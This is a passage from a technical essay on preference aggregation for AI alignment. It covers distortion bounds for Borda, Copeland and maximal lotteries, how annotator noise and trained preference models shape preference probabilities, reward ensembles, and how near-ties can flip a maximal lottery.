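The Borda rule picks the option with the highest average preference probability against the other options in the data. Halpern and colleagues explain that an unrestricted Bradley-Terry reward model, fitted to unlimited labels, ranks responses in the same order as Borda. Gölz and colleagues prove that Borda's distortion is at most the square of the lottery's, which is 6.4 at β = 5. They also prove that Borda's distortion is at least close to β when β is large.

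Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, tighten the upper bound to twice the lottery's, about 5.1 at β = 5, though the squared bound is still smaller when β is below about 3.8. They prove the same upper bound for Copeland's rule, which picks the option that wins the most head-to-head contests, and show that the rule's distortion can also come close to β. Copeland's rule matters in practice because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, many developers reduce several labels on a pair to a majority vote before they fit a reward model, which turns the aggregation into Copeland's rule.

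If there is a Condorcet winner, Copeland and the maximal lottery both pick it, so Copeland's extra distortion comes from tables without one. Alipour and Goyal also prove that every deterministic rule that uses only margins rounded to a fixed precision has a distortion of at least about (5/8)β for large β, compared with about β/2 for the maximal lottery. This is a reason to randomise when there is a cycle, even without considering fairness to minorities.

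Randomising the choice doesn't by itself keep distortion low. Under Alipour and Goyal's assumptions, the distortion of random dictatorship grows in proportion to the number of options. Suppose everyone gives one option a utility of 1 and 999 others a utility of 0. At β = 5, under Luce's rule, they name the good option first only 13% of the time, so random dictatorship achieves 13% of the possible utility. The maximal lottery always picks the good option, because that option wins 99% of its comparisons with any single rival.

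Without noise, even the lottery loses its guarantee. Suppose 51% of people give A a utility of 0.001 and B a utility of 0, while the other 49% give A 0 and B 1. If everyone always picks what they prefer, the lottery picks A, although B's average utility is almost a thousand times higher. That ratio grows without limit as the 0.001 shrinks towards zero. Researchers usually rule out such examples by requiring, for instance, that each person's utilities add up to one. But even then, as Gölz and colleagues recount, the distortion of every randomised rule grows at least with the square root of the number of options, and that of every deterministic rule at least with the square of that number. The bound for noisy choices does not depend on the number of options.

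### The 60/40 reversal in utilities

In the earlier 60/40 reversal, A's supporters pick A only 55% of the time, while B's supporters pick B 95% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 5, these frequencies imply that A's supporters prefer A by 0.04 in utility and B's supporters prefer B by 0.59. Among 100 people, A's supporters would gain a total of 2.4 if A were chosen, and B's supporters would gain 23.6 if B were chosen. A different shared β would rescale both totals without changing their ratio.

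On this view the lottery's choice of B is right, but on the majority view it is wrong, because 60 people would be better off with A and each of them counts once. The utility calculation cannot settle this disagreement because it weights preferences by intensity, and supporters of the majority view reject that weighting.

If everyone on the same side feels equally strongly, average utility always supports such a reversal. The minority can outweigh the majority only if each of its members contributes more, and because the curve flattens, its lead in utility per person is even larger than its lead in contributions. If feelings on one side are unequal, the pooled table can contradict both the majority and average utility. Suppose 20% of people prefer A by 1, 40% prefer A by 0.01 and 40% prefer B by 0.3. At β = 5, the pooled probability of A is about 0.48, so the lottery picks B, although A has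 a 60% majority and higher average utility.

### What the noise has to measure

The calculation treats a utility gap of 0.1 as equally important for everyone. Choices cannot confirm this, because someone with gaps twice as large and half the β would have the same choice probabilities. Assuming a common β therefore also assumes that utilities are comparable between people when measured in units of each person's noise. In the 60/40 case, A would have the higher average utility if B's supporters had a β more than 9.8 times that of A's supporters. That ratio seems large for two groups doing the same task under the same conditions, but it is more plausible if one group reads in a second language or clicks through the comparisons quickly.

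The ratio also depends on where zero utility is set. Suppose the 99% in the lower-bound example gave every option 0.5 more utility. Their choices would stay the same, and so would the difference of 0.006 between the average utilities, but the ratio would fall from 2.53 to 1.01. A developer who doesn't know where zero is can still rely on the bound as a worst case, but not as an estimate of the actual loss.

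The proof also works without an exact logistic curve, as long as a utility gap of d contributes between c · d and s · d to the margin, with the same positive c and s for all people and all pairs. The bound is then s/c. For example, if β varied between 1 and 5 across people or pairs, the bound would be about 5.4 instead of 2.5. If some people click at random, c is zero and there is no bound, because the outcome may matter most to those people.

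Noise from fatigue breaks the other condition. An annotator who errs in 10% of comparisons, whatever they are about, contributes 0.8 to the margin even when she barely cares, so no finite s is large enough. Difficulty can do more damage than fatigue. Suppose 60% of people prefer A by 0.01 because B contains a typo, and pick A 95% of the time because typos are easy to see. The other 40% prefer B by 0.5 because its advice suits them better, but noticing this takes careful reading, so they pick B only 70% of the time. The pooled probability of A is 0.69, but if each person's less-liked response has a utility of 0, B's average utility is 33 times A's. This worry seems realistic, because the students Agranov and Ortoleva studied were highly consistent when one gamble was obviously better, even though it was better by an average of only 2.5 cents.

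By contrast, it matters little whether people's departures from their usual preference are mistakes or momentary wishes. Alipour and Goyal describe the noise as a random disturbance of each utility. If the disturbances average zero, they don't change any option's average utility in a large population, so the distortion is the same whether or not the disturbances count as part of what people want.

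There may also be no utilities to recover. Shirali and colleagues concede that in some cases it is questionable whether a reward function exists, and that developers might then have to define their objectives in terms of choice probabilities. Without utilities, the maximal lottery is still well defined, but the guarantee about average utility is meaningless.

### Replies and extensions in 2026

Gölz and colleagues also consider policies that must stay within a fixed distance of the reference policy, measured by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. NLHF keeps the same bound relative to the best policy within that distance. For regularised NLHF, the bound compares the policy it produces only with policies no further from the reference policy. This is a weak standard for a policy that has hardly moved from the reference, and annotators' noise makes such policies more likely because it strengthens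 the penalty for moving away.

They found that ordinary RLHF can do far worse under the same constraint, with a distortion that grows exponentially in β. In their example, a popular response c appears in nearly all the comparisons, but the reference policy hardly ever produces it. The constraint prevents the trained policy from producing c often, so in effect it chooses between two other responses, a and b. The reward model scores a and b mainly by how often people prefer them to c. A tiny minority that loves b can therefore give b the higher score, even though nearly everyone else finds a somewhat useful and b useless.

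Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, reply that the exponential loss comes from this mismatch between the data and the reference policy and is not inherent in RLHF. They analyse a version of RLHF that limits how extreme the rewards can be. In a representative case, its distortion is proportional to βB, up to logarithmic factors, where B bounds the difference between the two distributions' log-probabilities. If the compared responses come from the reference policy, the distortion is at most a constant times β. The paper's plain-language summary calls the loss relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. The lottery still has the best possible worst case, but it improves on this version of RLHF by at most a constant factor when the developer collects labels on the model's own responses.

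Both results concern population averages, which can hide large losses for some people. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) therefore studies what causes each participant's loss. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an example with two equally common types of user, where one type values only the first response and the other values only the second. Every lottery has an average utility of 1/2, so even one that always gives half the people nothing has a distortion of 1. A policy that chooses responses based on each user's type can give everyone a utility of 1.

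Their method, GLHF, learns a single policy that uses information such as a user's settings to identify the user's groups. During training it keeps one lottery for each group and combines those of the user's groups, so it needs no separate lottery for each combination of groups. The groups may overlap, and one comparison per person is enough. The policy guarantees, for all groups simultaneously, that no fixed lottery has more than a small expected margin over it among a group's members. Under the Bradley-Terry model with a common β, this gives each group the bound of Gölz and colleagues relative to the best fixed lottery for that group. If group membership reveals nothing about preferences, no method can guarantee more.

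The guarantee is stronger for like-minded groups. Let r be the average utility that a group's members lose when they receive the group's best fixed lottery instead of their own favourites. With enough data, the policy's average utility is at most r × (bound − 1) below that lottery's. At β = 5 and r = 0.02, the shortfall is at most about 0.03. This version uses each person's loss relative to their favourite, so it doesn't depend on where zero is on the utility scale.

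Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per respondent for training and measured utility with ratings they had held back. The method's average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF. Both figures are far below the theoretical worst case for β = 5. Because the comparisons were simulated, the experiment does not test whether real people choose more consistently when they care more.

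## Preference probability as a trained model's estimate

Methods like NLHF take most of their preference probabilities from a trained preference model. Under ideal conditions, the model outputs the pooled probability of the annotators who supplied the labels. Real models deviate from this probability, and developers often transform the labels.

### How training produces 0.6

Suppose many annotators each label the same pair of responses once, and 60% of the labels favour A. Cross-entropy training, the usual method, penalises the model for each label by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotator's pick. If the model outputs q for A over B, its average penalty is

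−0.6 · log q − 0.4 · log(1 − q).

The penalty is lowest at q = 0.6, where 0.6/q = 0.4/(1 − q). With natural logarithms, it is 0.673 at q = 0.6, 0.693 at q = 0.5 and 0.984 at q = 0.9. In general, the output with the lowest penalty is the average label, which estimates the pooled probability.

The best output therefore includes the annotators' noise. If everyone prefers A but picks B by mistake 40% of the time, training favours an output of 0.6 over one near 1. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume that an annotator answers like a random draw from the population when careful and flips a coin otherwise. If the population share is 0.8 and annotators are careful 75% of the time, the model learns 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.725.

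Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the model. This includes the annotator's identity, the day of the week, the instructions she received and random errors in her judgment. Training averages over all of them with the same formula. In their example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly high-income customers, who would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. If 80% of customers feel this way and the rest want the information, the ideal output for the response that mentions the grant is 0.2.

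With graded labels, the model's estimate also reflects the strength of preferences. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so only the average label matters, as Liu and colleagues point out in their work on ordinal feedback. Suppose a developer records "slightly better" as 0.75. The model then gives the same output whether everyone finds A slightly better or three quarters find A clearly better and a quarter find B clearly better.

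### The output depends on who was asked

Munos and colleagues argue that a preference model, unlike a reward model, is essentially insensitive to which responses the annotators compared. It takes two responses as input, so its ideal output for a given pair doesn't depend on how often other responses appear in the data. Developers can therefore keep the preference model when the policy changes and add new labels. Munos and colleagues concede that a real model's accuracy still depends on how many labels it has for similar pairs.

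But the formula also contains a distribution ν of annotators, and the ideal output is the probability that a person drawn from ν prefers A. Suppose a developer first collects 1,000 labels for a pair from contractors, 70% of whom pick A, and later adds 3,000 labels from users, 40% of whom pick A. The ideal output falls from 0.7 to 0.475 even though nobody has changed their mind, and the lottery over these two options switches from A to B.

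Filtering labels has a similar effect. According to Liu and colleagues, the team behind Meta's Llama 3 asked annotators to grade each preference as significantly, clearly, slightly or marginally better, but discarded the two weakest grades in training. Imagine 100 annotators with the following opinions:

| | Clearly better | Slightly better |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 15 | 45 |
| **B** | 30 | 10 |

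A's preference probability is 0.6 if all the labels count. Without the "slightly better" labels, it is 15 out of 45, or 0.33. A developer may want this, but the number then describes only people with strong opinions about the pair.

### One label per pair

Often each pair has only one label, so the model has to learn from similar pairs. Dong and colleagues analyse models that first convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. If two pairs have the same embeddings, the model must give both the same output, and its best output is the average of their pooled probabilities. Suppose annotators pick the first response 90% of the time in one pair and 30% of the time in another, and the two pairs are equally common. The model then outputs 0.6 for both, which puts the wrong response ahead in the second pair.

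The model would still pass the usual calibration test. A model is *calibrated* if, among all the pairs for which it outputs 0.6, 60% of labels favour the first response, and likewise for every other output. Here the average of 90% and 30% is 60%. A developer can run this test with one label per pair, but it cannot show that any particular entry is right. Checking an entry requires several people to judge the same pair.

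A flexible model may also memorise its labels. The training loss on a single label falls towards zero as the output for the chosen response approaches 1, so memorisation drives outputs towards 0 or 1 even if people are split 60 to 40. Other parts of training, such as a penalty on large scores, pull outputs towards 1/2. Siththaranjan and colleagues include this penalty in their analysis of reward models so that a unique best fit always exists.

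Even a uniform error of this kind can change the lottery. Suppose a beats b with a pooled probability of 0.8, b beats c with 0.6 and c beats a with 0.6. The three-option formula then gives c a lottery probability of 0.6. An overconfident model that doubles all the log-odds outputs 0.94, 0.69 and 0.69. The winner of each pair stays the same, but c's lottery probability falls to 0.53. The three outputs also add up to 2.33, above the cycle-sum test's limit of 2. A failed test may therefore result from an overconfident model rather than from annotators with cyclic preferences.

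### When the order of the responses matters

The game behind the lottery requires the preference probability of A over B and that of B over A to add up to 1. Munos and colleagues assume this, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) calls the property critical. A reward model has it automatically because it scores each response separately. A preference model takes the two responses as input in some order, and its output may depend on that order.

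Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, measured this effect in two small language models used as judges, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. They presented each pair in both orders and added the two probabilities. Before further training, the sum differed from 1 by an average of 0.17 to 0.22 for Gemma and 0.31 to 0.35 for Qwen, depending on how the researchers obtained the probability. When Qwen output a probability directly, it favoured the same response in both orders for only half the pairs. The best training method reduced the average difference to about 0.10 for both models.

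A developer can average the judge's probabilities over the two orders. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the averages are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The game is then well defined, but the 0.6 combines a verdict for A with a contradictory verdict for B, and it should not be read as a 60% majority.

Averaging over the two orders may also distort the margins. Suppose a judge would output 0.8 for one pair and 0.6 for another if order didn't matter, but coming first multiplies a response's odds by four and coming second divides them by four. The averages are 0.72 and 0.56, so the first margin shrinks to 74% of its size and the second to 65%. When the preferences form a cycle, this uneven shrinkage changes the lottery.

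### Outputs that count nobody

Munos and colleagues suggest starting the preference model from a language model prompted to choose between two answers. Developers can then refine it with human labels. Until they do, its output doesn't estimate any annotators' choices, even if the prompt uses the wording annotators see. After refinement, the model may still make its original judgments where human labels are scarce.

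One can get a probability from such a judge by asking it for a number, by reading off the probabilities it assigns to the answers "A" and "B", or by asking for a verdict many times and counting. Counting verdicts measures the judge's own choice probability, so more repetitions make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the human split. When Li and colleagues raised the number of verdicts from 10 to 30, Gemma's mean squared error against their target split barely changed, from 0.125 to 0.122.

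Training helped more. The researchers rewarded the model with 1 − (p − y)², where p is its stated probability and y is a single label, 0 or 1. If labels favour a response with probability p\*, the expected reward is highest when the model states p\*, so single labels are enough in principle. With 50,000 prompts and one label each, this method reduced Gemma's error to 0.076, compared with 0.097 for ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 prompts with ten labels each. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of prompts, although the training methods also differed.

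A squared error of 0.076 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.28, enough to confuse a tie with a 78% majority. The target was itself an estimate from ten verdicts, but this accounts for at most 0.025 of the squared error. More importantly, the verdicts came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, playing randomly chosen personas, and not from people. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can learn to imitate a larger model's simulated population.

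### Do the outputs match human splits?

Many tests against real people only check whether a judge agrees with the majority. In Li and colleagues' test on human data, their trained Gemma model agreed with the majority of three annotators in 73% of cases, compared with 66% for OpenAI's GPT-4. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports that GPT-5-Thinking, a later OpenAI model, agreed with the majority of three experts in 75.3% of cases, in a sample of 100. These figures show how often a judge gets the sign of the margin right, but not how accurately it estimates the margin's size. A judge could agree with every majority and still output 1 for each pair on which people are split 60 to 40.

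An LLM judge's preference probability of 0.5 is poor evidence that people are divided. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) tests whether judges are uncertain about the same cases on which people disagree. On 961 cases from MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers, the spread of a judge's verdicts correlated only weakly with the spread of human verdicts, and not at all for a small Llama model that ranked pairs. On 1,000 responses from the HelpSteer2 dataset, the correlation was weak for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and absent for complexity and verbosity.

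*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) measures how well models' scores match people's on 500 comparisons. For Llama 3.1 70B, the rank correlation was 0.43 overall, but only 0.26 on the 60% of comparisons where people disagreed most. One reward model's correlation fell from 0.25 overall to 0.11 on the most disputed 65%. Part of the decline may be statistical, since average human scores probably vary less among disputed comparisons. Still, the exact preference probability matters most for those comparisons.

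*Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) proposes training judges on the distribution of human verdicts instead of one verdict per case, and researchers have begun to do so. The judges in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better. To read a judge's output as a population share, a developer would have to test that judge on similar prompts, with several human labels per pair.

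### What a scalar reward does to the table

Standard RLHF trains a reward model rather than a preference model. If labels are unlimited and scores are unrestricted, the reward model's scores rank the responses in Borda order. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for labels with hidden context, and Halpern and colleagues give a short proof in their survey.

At the best fit, a small change in the score r(y) of a response y leaves the average penalty unchanged. Setting the derivative to zero gives

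average over rivals z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over rivals z of P(y ≻ z),

where σ is the logistic function. The right-hand side is y's Borda score, with rivals weighted by how often they appear in the training data. The left-hand side increases with r(y), and it is the same function of the score for every response. A response therefore has a higher score than another exactly when its Borda score is higher.

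So the reward model matches each response's average but not the individual entries. Take the first population from the colour experiment described earlier, and suppose the three colours appear equally often. Solving the equations then gives these probabilities:

| | From the labels | From the fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Blue over red | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Blue over green | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Red over green | 1.00 | 0.82 |

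In both columns, red's two probabilities add up to 1.4 and blue's add up to 1.2. But blue is the Condorcet winner under the labels, while red is the winner under the fitted reward.

A reward model gives each response a score, so the response with the highest score is a Condorcet winner, as it would be under one person's stable utilities. The maximal lottery computed from the model therefore always picks that response, whatever the annotators chose, unless responses tie for first place. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 2/3. The three Borda scores are then equal, and so are the fitted rewards. The maximal lottery computed from the labels is uniform, but any small error that breaks the tie for first place makes the reward model's lottery pick one response every time.

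The winner also depends on which responses developers sample. In the colour example, green loses to both other colours, but red has a higher Borda score than blue only if green makes up more than 20% of the sampled responses. An ideal preference model doesn't have this problem, so the insensitivity that Munos and colleagues claim is a real advantage.

### Majority votes before training

Reducing several labels to a majority vote also changes the table that a preference model learns. If the pooled probability is p and developers ask three randomly drawn annotators, the majority picks A with probability

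p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

For p = 0.55 with three annotators per pair, this is 0.575, so a preference model trained on the majority labels would ideally output 0.575 instead of 0.55. With 101 annotators per pair it would output about 0.84, and with 1,001 more than 0.99. Three annotators preserve most of the information about the size of the margin, but as their number grows, every margin approaches 1 or −1 and only its sign is preserved.

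A majority vote among three annotators changes a margin m to (3m − m³)/2. This increases small margins by almost half but large ones only slightly, because they are already close to 1. Take a cycle in which a beats b with probability 0.9, b beats c with probability 0.55 and c beats a with probability 0.55. The maximal lottery computed from single labels gives c a probability of 0.80. Majority votes among three annotators reduce this to 0.76, and votes among very many annotators reduce it to 1/3.

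The transformed margin is an odd function of the original one, so population-consistency may fail, as it does with cubed margins. The transformation can also turn a possible population's probabilities into ones that no population could have. The three probabilities in the example add up to exactly 2, but after votes of three they add up to 2.12.

Majority votes remove some noise. If everyone prefers A but errs 25% of the time, a vote of three picks A 84% of the time instead of 75%. But a vote has the same effect when a quarter of people really prefer B, because the result depends only on the pooled probability. Developers who treat the minority's labels as noise, as many do according to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, assume that those people made mistakes.

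### An electorate that fits the model

Once the model's probabilities for the two orders of each pair add up to 1, one can construct an electorate for its table, as for any other. All the guarantees for voters hold for this imagined electorate. Whether they also hold for the annotators depends on how accurate the model is.

One guarantee of maximal lotteries holds approximately when the model's estimates are slightly off. In the model's table, the lottery has an expected preference probability of at least 1/2 against every rival. If every estimate is within ε of the true pooled probability, the lottery's true expected preference probability against any rival is at least 1/2 − ε. With ε = 0.1, annotators would pick any given rival over the lottery's choice at most 60% of the time.

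A small average error isn't enough, because the lottery may concentrate on responses that the model overrates. This is one reason to keep the policy close to the reference policy. Munos and colleagues justify their penalty partly on the grounds that the preference model can be more accurate for responses that the reference policy tends to produce.

Participation is harder to guarantee for a trained model, because the argument for it assumed that a new voter changes the table only by adding her own vote. A new annotator's labels change the model's parameters, so they can also change its outputs for pairs she never saw, possibly in a direction she wouldn't like. Population-consistency has a similar problem, because a model trained on two groups' labels together doesn't generally output the average of what two separately trained models would output.

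A trained model may also fail to reproduce unanimity among annotators, because with finite scores, it outputs a probability below 1 even if they all pick a over b every time.

### Reward ensembles that stand in for annotators

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) try to make the table's probabilities match the shares of annotators by training several reward models at once. Each model has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The ensemble is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair, the total weight of the models that prefer A equals the share of annotators who prefer A. If 60% of annotators prefer A, models with a total weight of 0.6 should score A higher and the rest should score B higher.

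Each reward model ranks the responses consistently, so the ensemble is a small electorate whose voters are the models. Its preference table always passes the cycle-sum test, whereas the output of a general preference model may not. If a maximal lottery is computed from this table, its guarantees hold for those voters.

The researchers measure calibration by the average squared difference between the ensemble's share and the annotators' share. They prove that on the order of 1/ε reward models are enough to keep this error at or below ε. Small ensembles work for the same reason small opinion polls do. If we draw k annotators at random and give each a reward model that matches her preferences, the expected squared error on any pair is at most 1/(4k), so 25 models are enough for an error of 0.01. But even with a single prompt and exact shares for every pair, no efficient algorithm can find a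 perfectly calibrated ensemble unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe.

In practice they add one reward model at a time, train it on the error that remains and then adjust all the weights. They tested ensembles of up to eight models, built on Llama 3 8B, on four datasets:

| Dataset | Pairs | Average raters per pair | Average majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
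| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.56 | 84% |

The raters in PersonalLLM, by far the largest dataset, are models rather than people. The average majority is also hard to interpret when there are few raters, since three people flipping coins would produce an average majority of 75%.

With only two to four reward models, the ensembles had a lower calibration error on new prompts than any single deterministic reward could achieve. That standard is fairly easy to beat, because a single deterministic reward has to assign one response in each pair a probability of 1. On a pair with a share of 0.6, its squared error is therefore at least 0.16, while a preference model that outputs 0.6 has no error. The comparison shows that several reward models represent disagreement better than one, but not that they estimate shares better than a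 good preference model.

Different populations can produce the same table, so the ensemble's members don't correspond to identifiable groups, and their first choices may not match people's first choices. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge both limits in the 2025 paper and aim only to find one mixture that fits. The limits matter for one use they propose, which is to draw a reward model according to its weight and answer with the policy trained on it. This is random dictatorship among artificial voters, and unlike the maximal lottery, its result depends on which mixture the training found.

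Their definition assumes that every annotator has a fixed preference. If every annotator prefers A but picks B 40% of the time, a calibrated ensemble gives 40% of its weight to reward models that rank B above A. If developers then sampled policies in proportion to these weights, 40% of the answers would reflect a preference for B that no annotator holds.

Horwitz and colleagues object that a response that part of the population loves and another part hates can have the same expected preference probability as one that is broadly acceptable. They therefore change the game so that players use a risk measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes than an average does. The theory allows players to apply this measure to outcomes across groups of annotators, but the developer then needs a separate preference probability for each group, which a preference model trained on anonymous labels doesn't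 provide.

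## How false near-ties arise and what they do to the lottery

A preference probability of 0.5 gives a margin of zero, which looks like a simple tie. At least four different situations can produce it:

| Situation | Example with 100 people |
|---|---|
| Even split | 50 always pick A and 50 always pick B |
| Indifference | Nobody cares, and everyone picks at random |
| Hidden majority | 60 prefer A and pick it 60% of the time, while 40 prefer B and pick it 65% of the time |
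| No information | Nobody has compared A with B, and the model outputs 0.5 |

If people are evenly split between two responses, either one disappoints half of them. A coin toss gives both sides the same chance, so over many answers each side gets what it wants about half the time. It would be better to give each user the response they prefer, or to find a third response that both sides like.

If everyone is indifferent, nobody loses from any choice. A developer can always pick the shorter response and doesn't need a lottery.

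If inconsistent answers hide a majority for A, a developer who wants to follow the majority should pick A every time. This is true whether the majority prefers A strongly or only slightly, but it assumes that their picks of B are mistakes and not changes in what they want.

If nobody has compared the two responses, 0.5 is only a placeholder. It makes sense to collect labels and to leave the model's behaviour on this prompt unchanged until then.

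With only A and B to choose from, the maximal lottery treats all four situations alike. Every lottery over A and B is maximal when the margin is zero. The rule therefore doesn't require a coin toss for the evenly split population or pick A for the hidden majority. More labels of the same kind wouldn't help. As Halpern and colleagues explain, one comparison per person is not enough to distinguish an indifferent population from one split between strong opposing preferences, because people pick each option equally often in both.

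*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes between noise and signal in annotators' disagreements. Noise comes from lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and similar errors, and the paper recommends fixing its causes. Signal arises when a task makes annotators draw on their own beliefs and experiences, and the paper recommends recording and analysing it. A recorded preference probability of 0.5 may reflect either, and a developer who mistakes noise for signal will randomise between a response that most people want and one that they don't.

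### A unanimous preference that looks like a tie

Suppose answers A and B to a medical question are identical except for one digit in a dose, and the dose in B is wrong. Everyone would rather have the correct dose. But an annotator has only a 10% chance of noticing the difference, and if she misses it, she picks at random. She picks A with probability 0.1 + 0.9/2 = 0.55.

If every annotator chooses A with probability 0.55, A's majority share and majority margin are both 1. Its pooled probability is 0.55, so its pooled margin is only 0.10.

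Count each label for A as 1 and each label for B as −1. The average of n independent labels then estimates the pooled margin m, with a standard error of √((1 − m²)/n). For m to be at least two standard errors away from zero, the developer needs

n ≥ 4(1 − m²)/m².

A margin of 0.10 requires 396 labels, and the recorded margin then has the right sign about 98% of the time. If annotators always noticed the digit, one label would be enough.

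Since a uniform error rate e multiplies every margin by 1 − 2e, it raises the number of labels by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² if the margin was already small. That factor is 4 for an error rate of 25%, 25 for 40% and 100 for 45%. The formula gives these label counts:

| Margin without errors | No errors | 25% errors | 40% errors | 45% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 96 | 396 |
| 1/3 | 32 | 140 | 896 | 3,596 |
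| 0.2 | 96 | 396 | 2,496 | 9,996 |

Two standard errors is a modest requirement. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) asks for enough labels to give a 90% chance of detecting the difference with a conventional significance test. For a margin of m, Lee's rule of thumb works out to about 10.5/m² labels, or roughly 1,050 for a margin of 0.10.

Actual datasets usually have far fewer labels on each pair of responses. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), the MultiPref dataset contains 10,461 comparisons with four labels each, two from crowdworkers and two from screened experts. If four annotators compared the two doses, A would lead 39% of the time, B would lead 24% of the time, and they would tie 37% of the time. Four people drawn from an evenly split population would tie 37.5% of the time, so a tie is almost no help in telling which of these populations the annotators came from.

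Near-ties are also common where there are many more labels. Lee found that on Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), 17.6% of model pairs with at least 200 votes, not counting votes for a tie, had a preference probability between 0.4 and 0.6. On BigCodeArena, a similar platform for code, the share was 41%. Lee concludes that comparisons are often inconclusive because there were too few votes, not because the models are equally good. We can't tell from the votes how many of these near-ties hide a larger majority. Even unlimited labels for the two doses would establish only that the pooled probability is 0.55, not that everyone prefers A.

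Whether error rates of 45% are realistic depends on the pair. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared chatbot responses to their own questions and repeated some of the comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response again in 17 of 29 cases (58.6%) when they had first called it "slightly better", and in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) when they had called it "much better". An error rate of 29% would produce about the same consistency as on the "slightly better" pairs, and would multiply the number of labels needed by nearly six.

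The sample is small, and some participants may have moved to "about the same" instead of switching sides. But the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences, so people would probably be less consistent about responses that are nearly identical. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), which compares systems that answer questions at length, likewise reports that annotators agreed less when the systems were close in quality. Agreement rose substantially when the researchers kept only three clearly different systems. Lower agreement can also reflect real differences of opinion, but the paper reports that similar systems were harder to judge. Errors are thus probably most common on pairs whose margins are already small.

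### The jump at zero

A small margin with the wrong sign can change the whole lottery. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, the preferences of Ana, Bob and Carla form a cycle in which red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, each by a margin of 1/3. If each of them makes errors in 45% of their comparisons of red with blue and none in the others, the pooled margin of red over blue falls from 1/3 to 1/30.

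A developer who collects 100 labels on red and blue would almost never get the sign wrong if there were no errors. The normal approximation puts the chance at about 0.0002. With the errors, it is about 0.37. If the other two margins are recorded correctly, the three-option formula gives these lotteries:

| Recorded margin of red over blue | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
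| 1/30 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Just above 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Just below 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Once the sign is wrong, blue beats both other colours, so it is a Condorcet winner and gets all the probability. The lottery picks red 49% of the time if 51 of the 100 labels favour red, but never if only 49 do.

The lottery can jump in the same way for other tables. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that the NLHF solution must randomise when there is no Condorcet winner. The sign of the margin that is hardest to measure can therefore determine whether the policy randomises.

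At an exact tie between red and blue, there are many maximal lotteries. A lottery must score at least zero against each colour, and with a margin of zero between red and blue, the conditions become:

- against red: p(green)/3 ≥ 0, which is always true
- against blue: −p(green)/3 ≥ 0, so green gets nothing
- against green: p(blue) ≥ p(red)

Any lottery that gives green zero probability and blue at least one half is therefore maximal. These lotteries range from an even mixture of red and blue to blue alone, the two lotteries on either side of the jump. The lottery a developer gets may depend on the software that solves the game.

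Social choice theorists can treat such cases as negligible because exact ties are rare in large electorates, but ties are common when there are few labels. Red and blue tie about 8% of the time with 100 labels and more than a third of the time with four. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* notes that if an electorate has several maximal lotteries, adding any one voter with a strict ranking leaves exactly one. This is useful in an election because the rule rarely needs a separate tie-breaker, but when labels are noisy, the one that breaks the tie may be a guess.

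Swamy and colleagues similarly criticise reward models for breaking ties on the basis of noisy data. They call this "entirely arbitrary" and suggest randomising with the maximal lottery instead. But in their example of two options with equal support, if a preference model outputs 0.501 for one option, the lottery also picks that option every time. The lottery randomises reliably when the margins form a clear cycle, but not when two options are almost tied.

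In regularised NLHF, the probability of choosing A changes gradually with its margin over B instead of jumping when the margin changes sign. If the reference policy produces the two options equally often, the odds of A over B in the regularised solution are e^(m/(2τ)), where m is A's margin and τ is the weight of the penalty. At τ = 0.05, a recorded margin of 0.10 gives A a probability of 0.73, and a margin of −0.10 gives it 0.27. Regularisation therefore reduces the harm from getting the sign wrong, but also the benefit of getting it right. In the example with the two doses, the model would still give the wrong dose 27% of the time even if the developer measured the pooled margin perfectly.

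Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, call a policy that relies on slim margins a "fragile consensus". Their method covers all tables within a chosen distance of the recorded one and looks for the policy with the best worst-case result. They tested it on 60 three-option cycles much like the one with the colours. In each cycle, two margins were between 0.5 and 0.8, and the third was between 0.03 and 0.08, so slim that a very small change to the table would reverse it.

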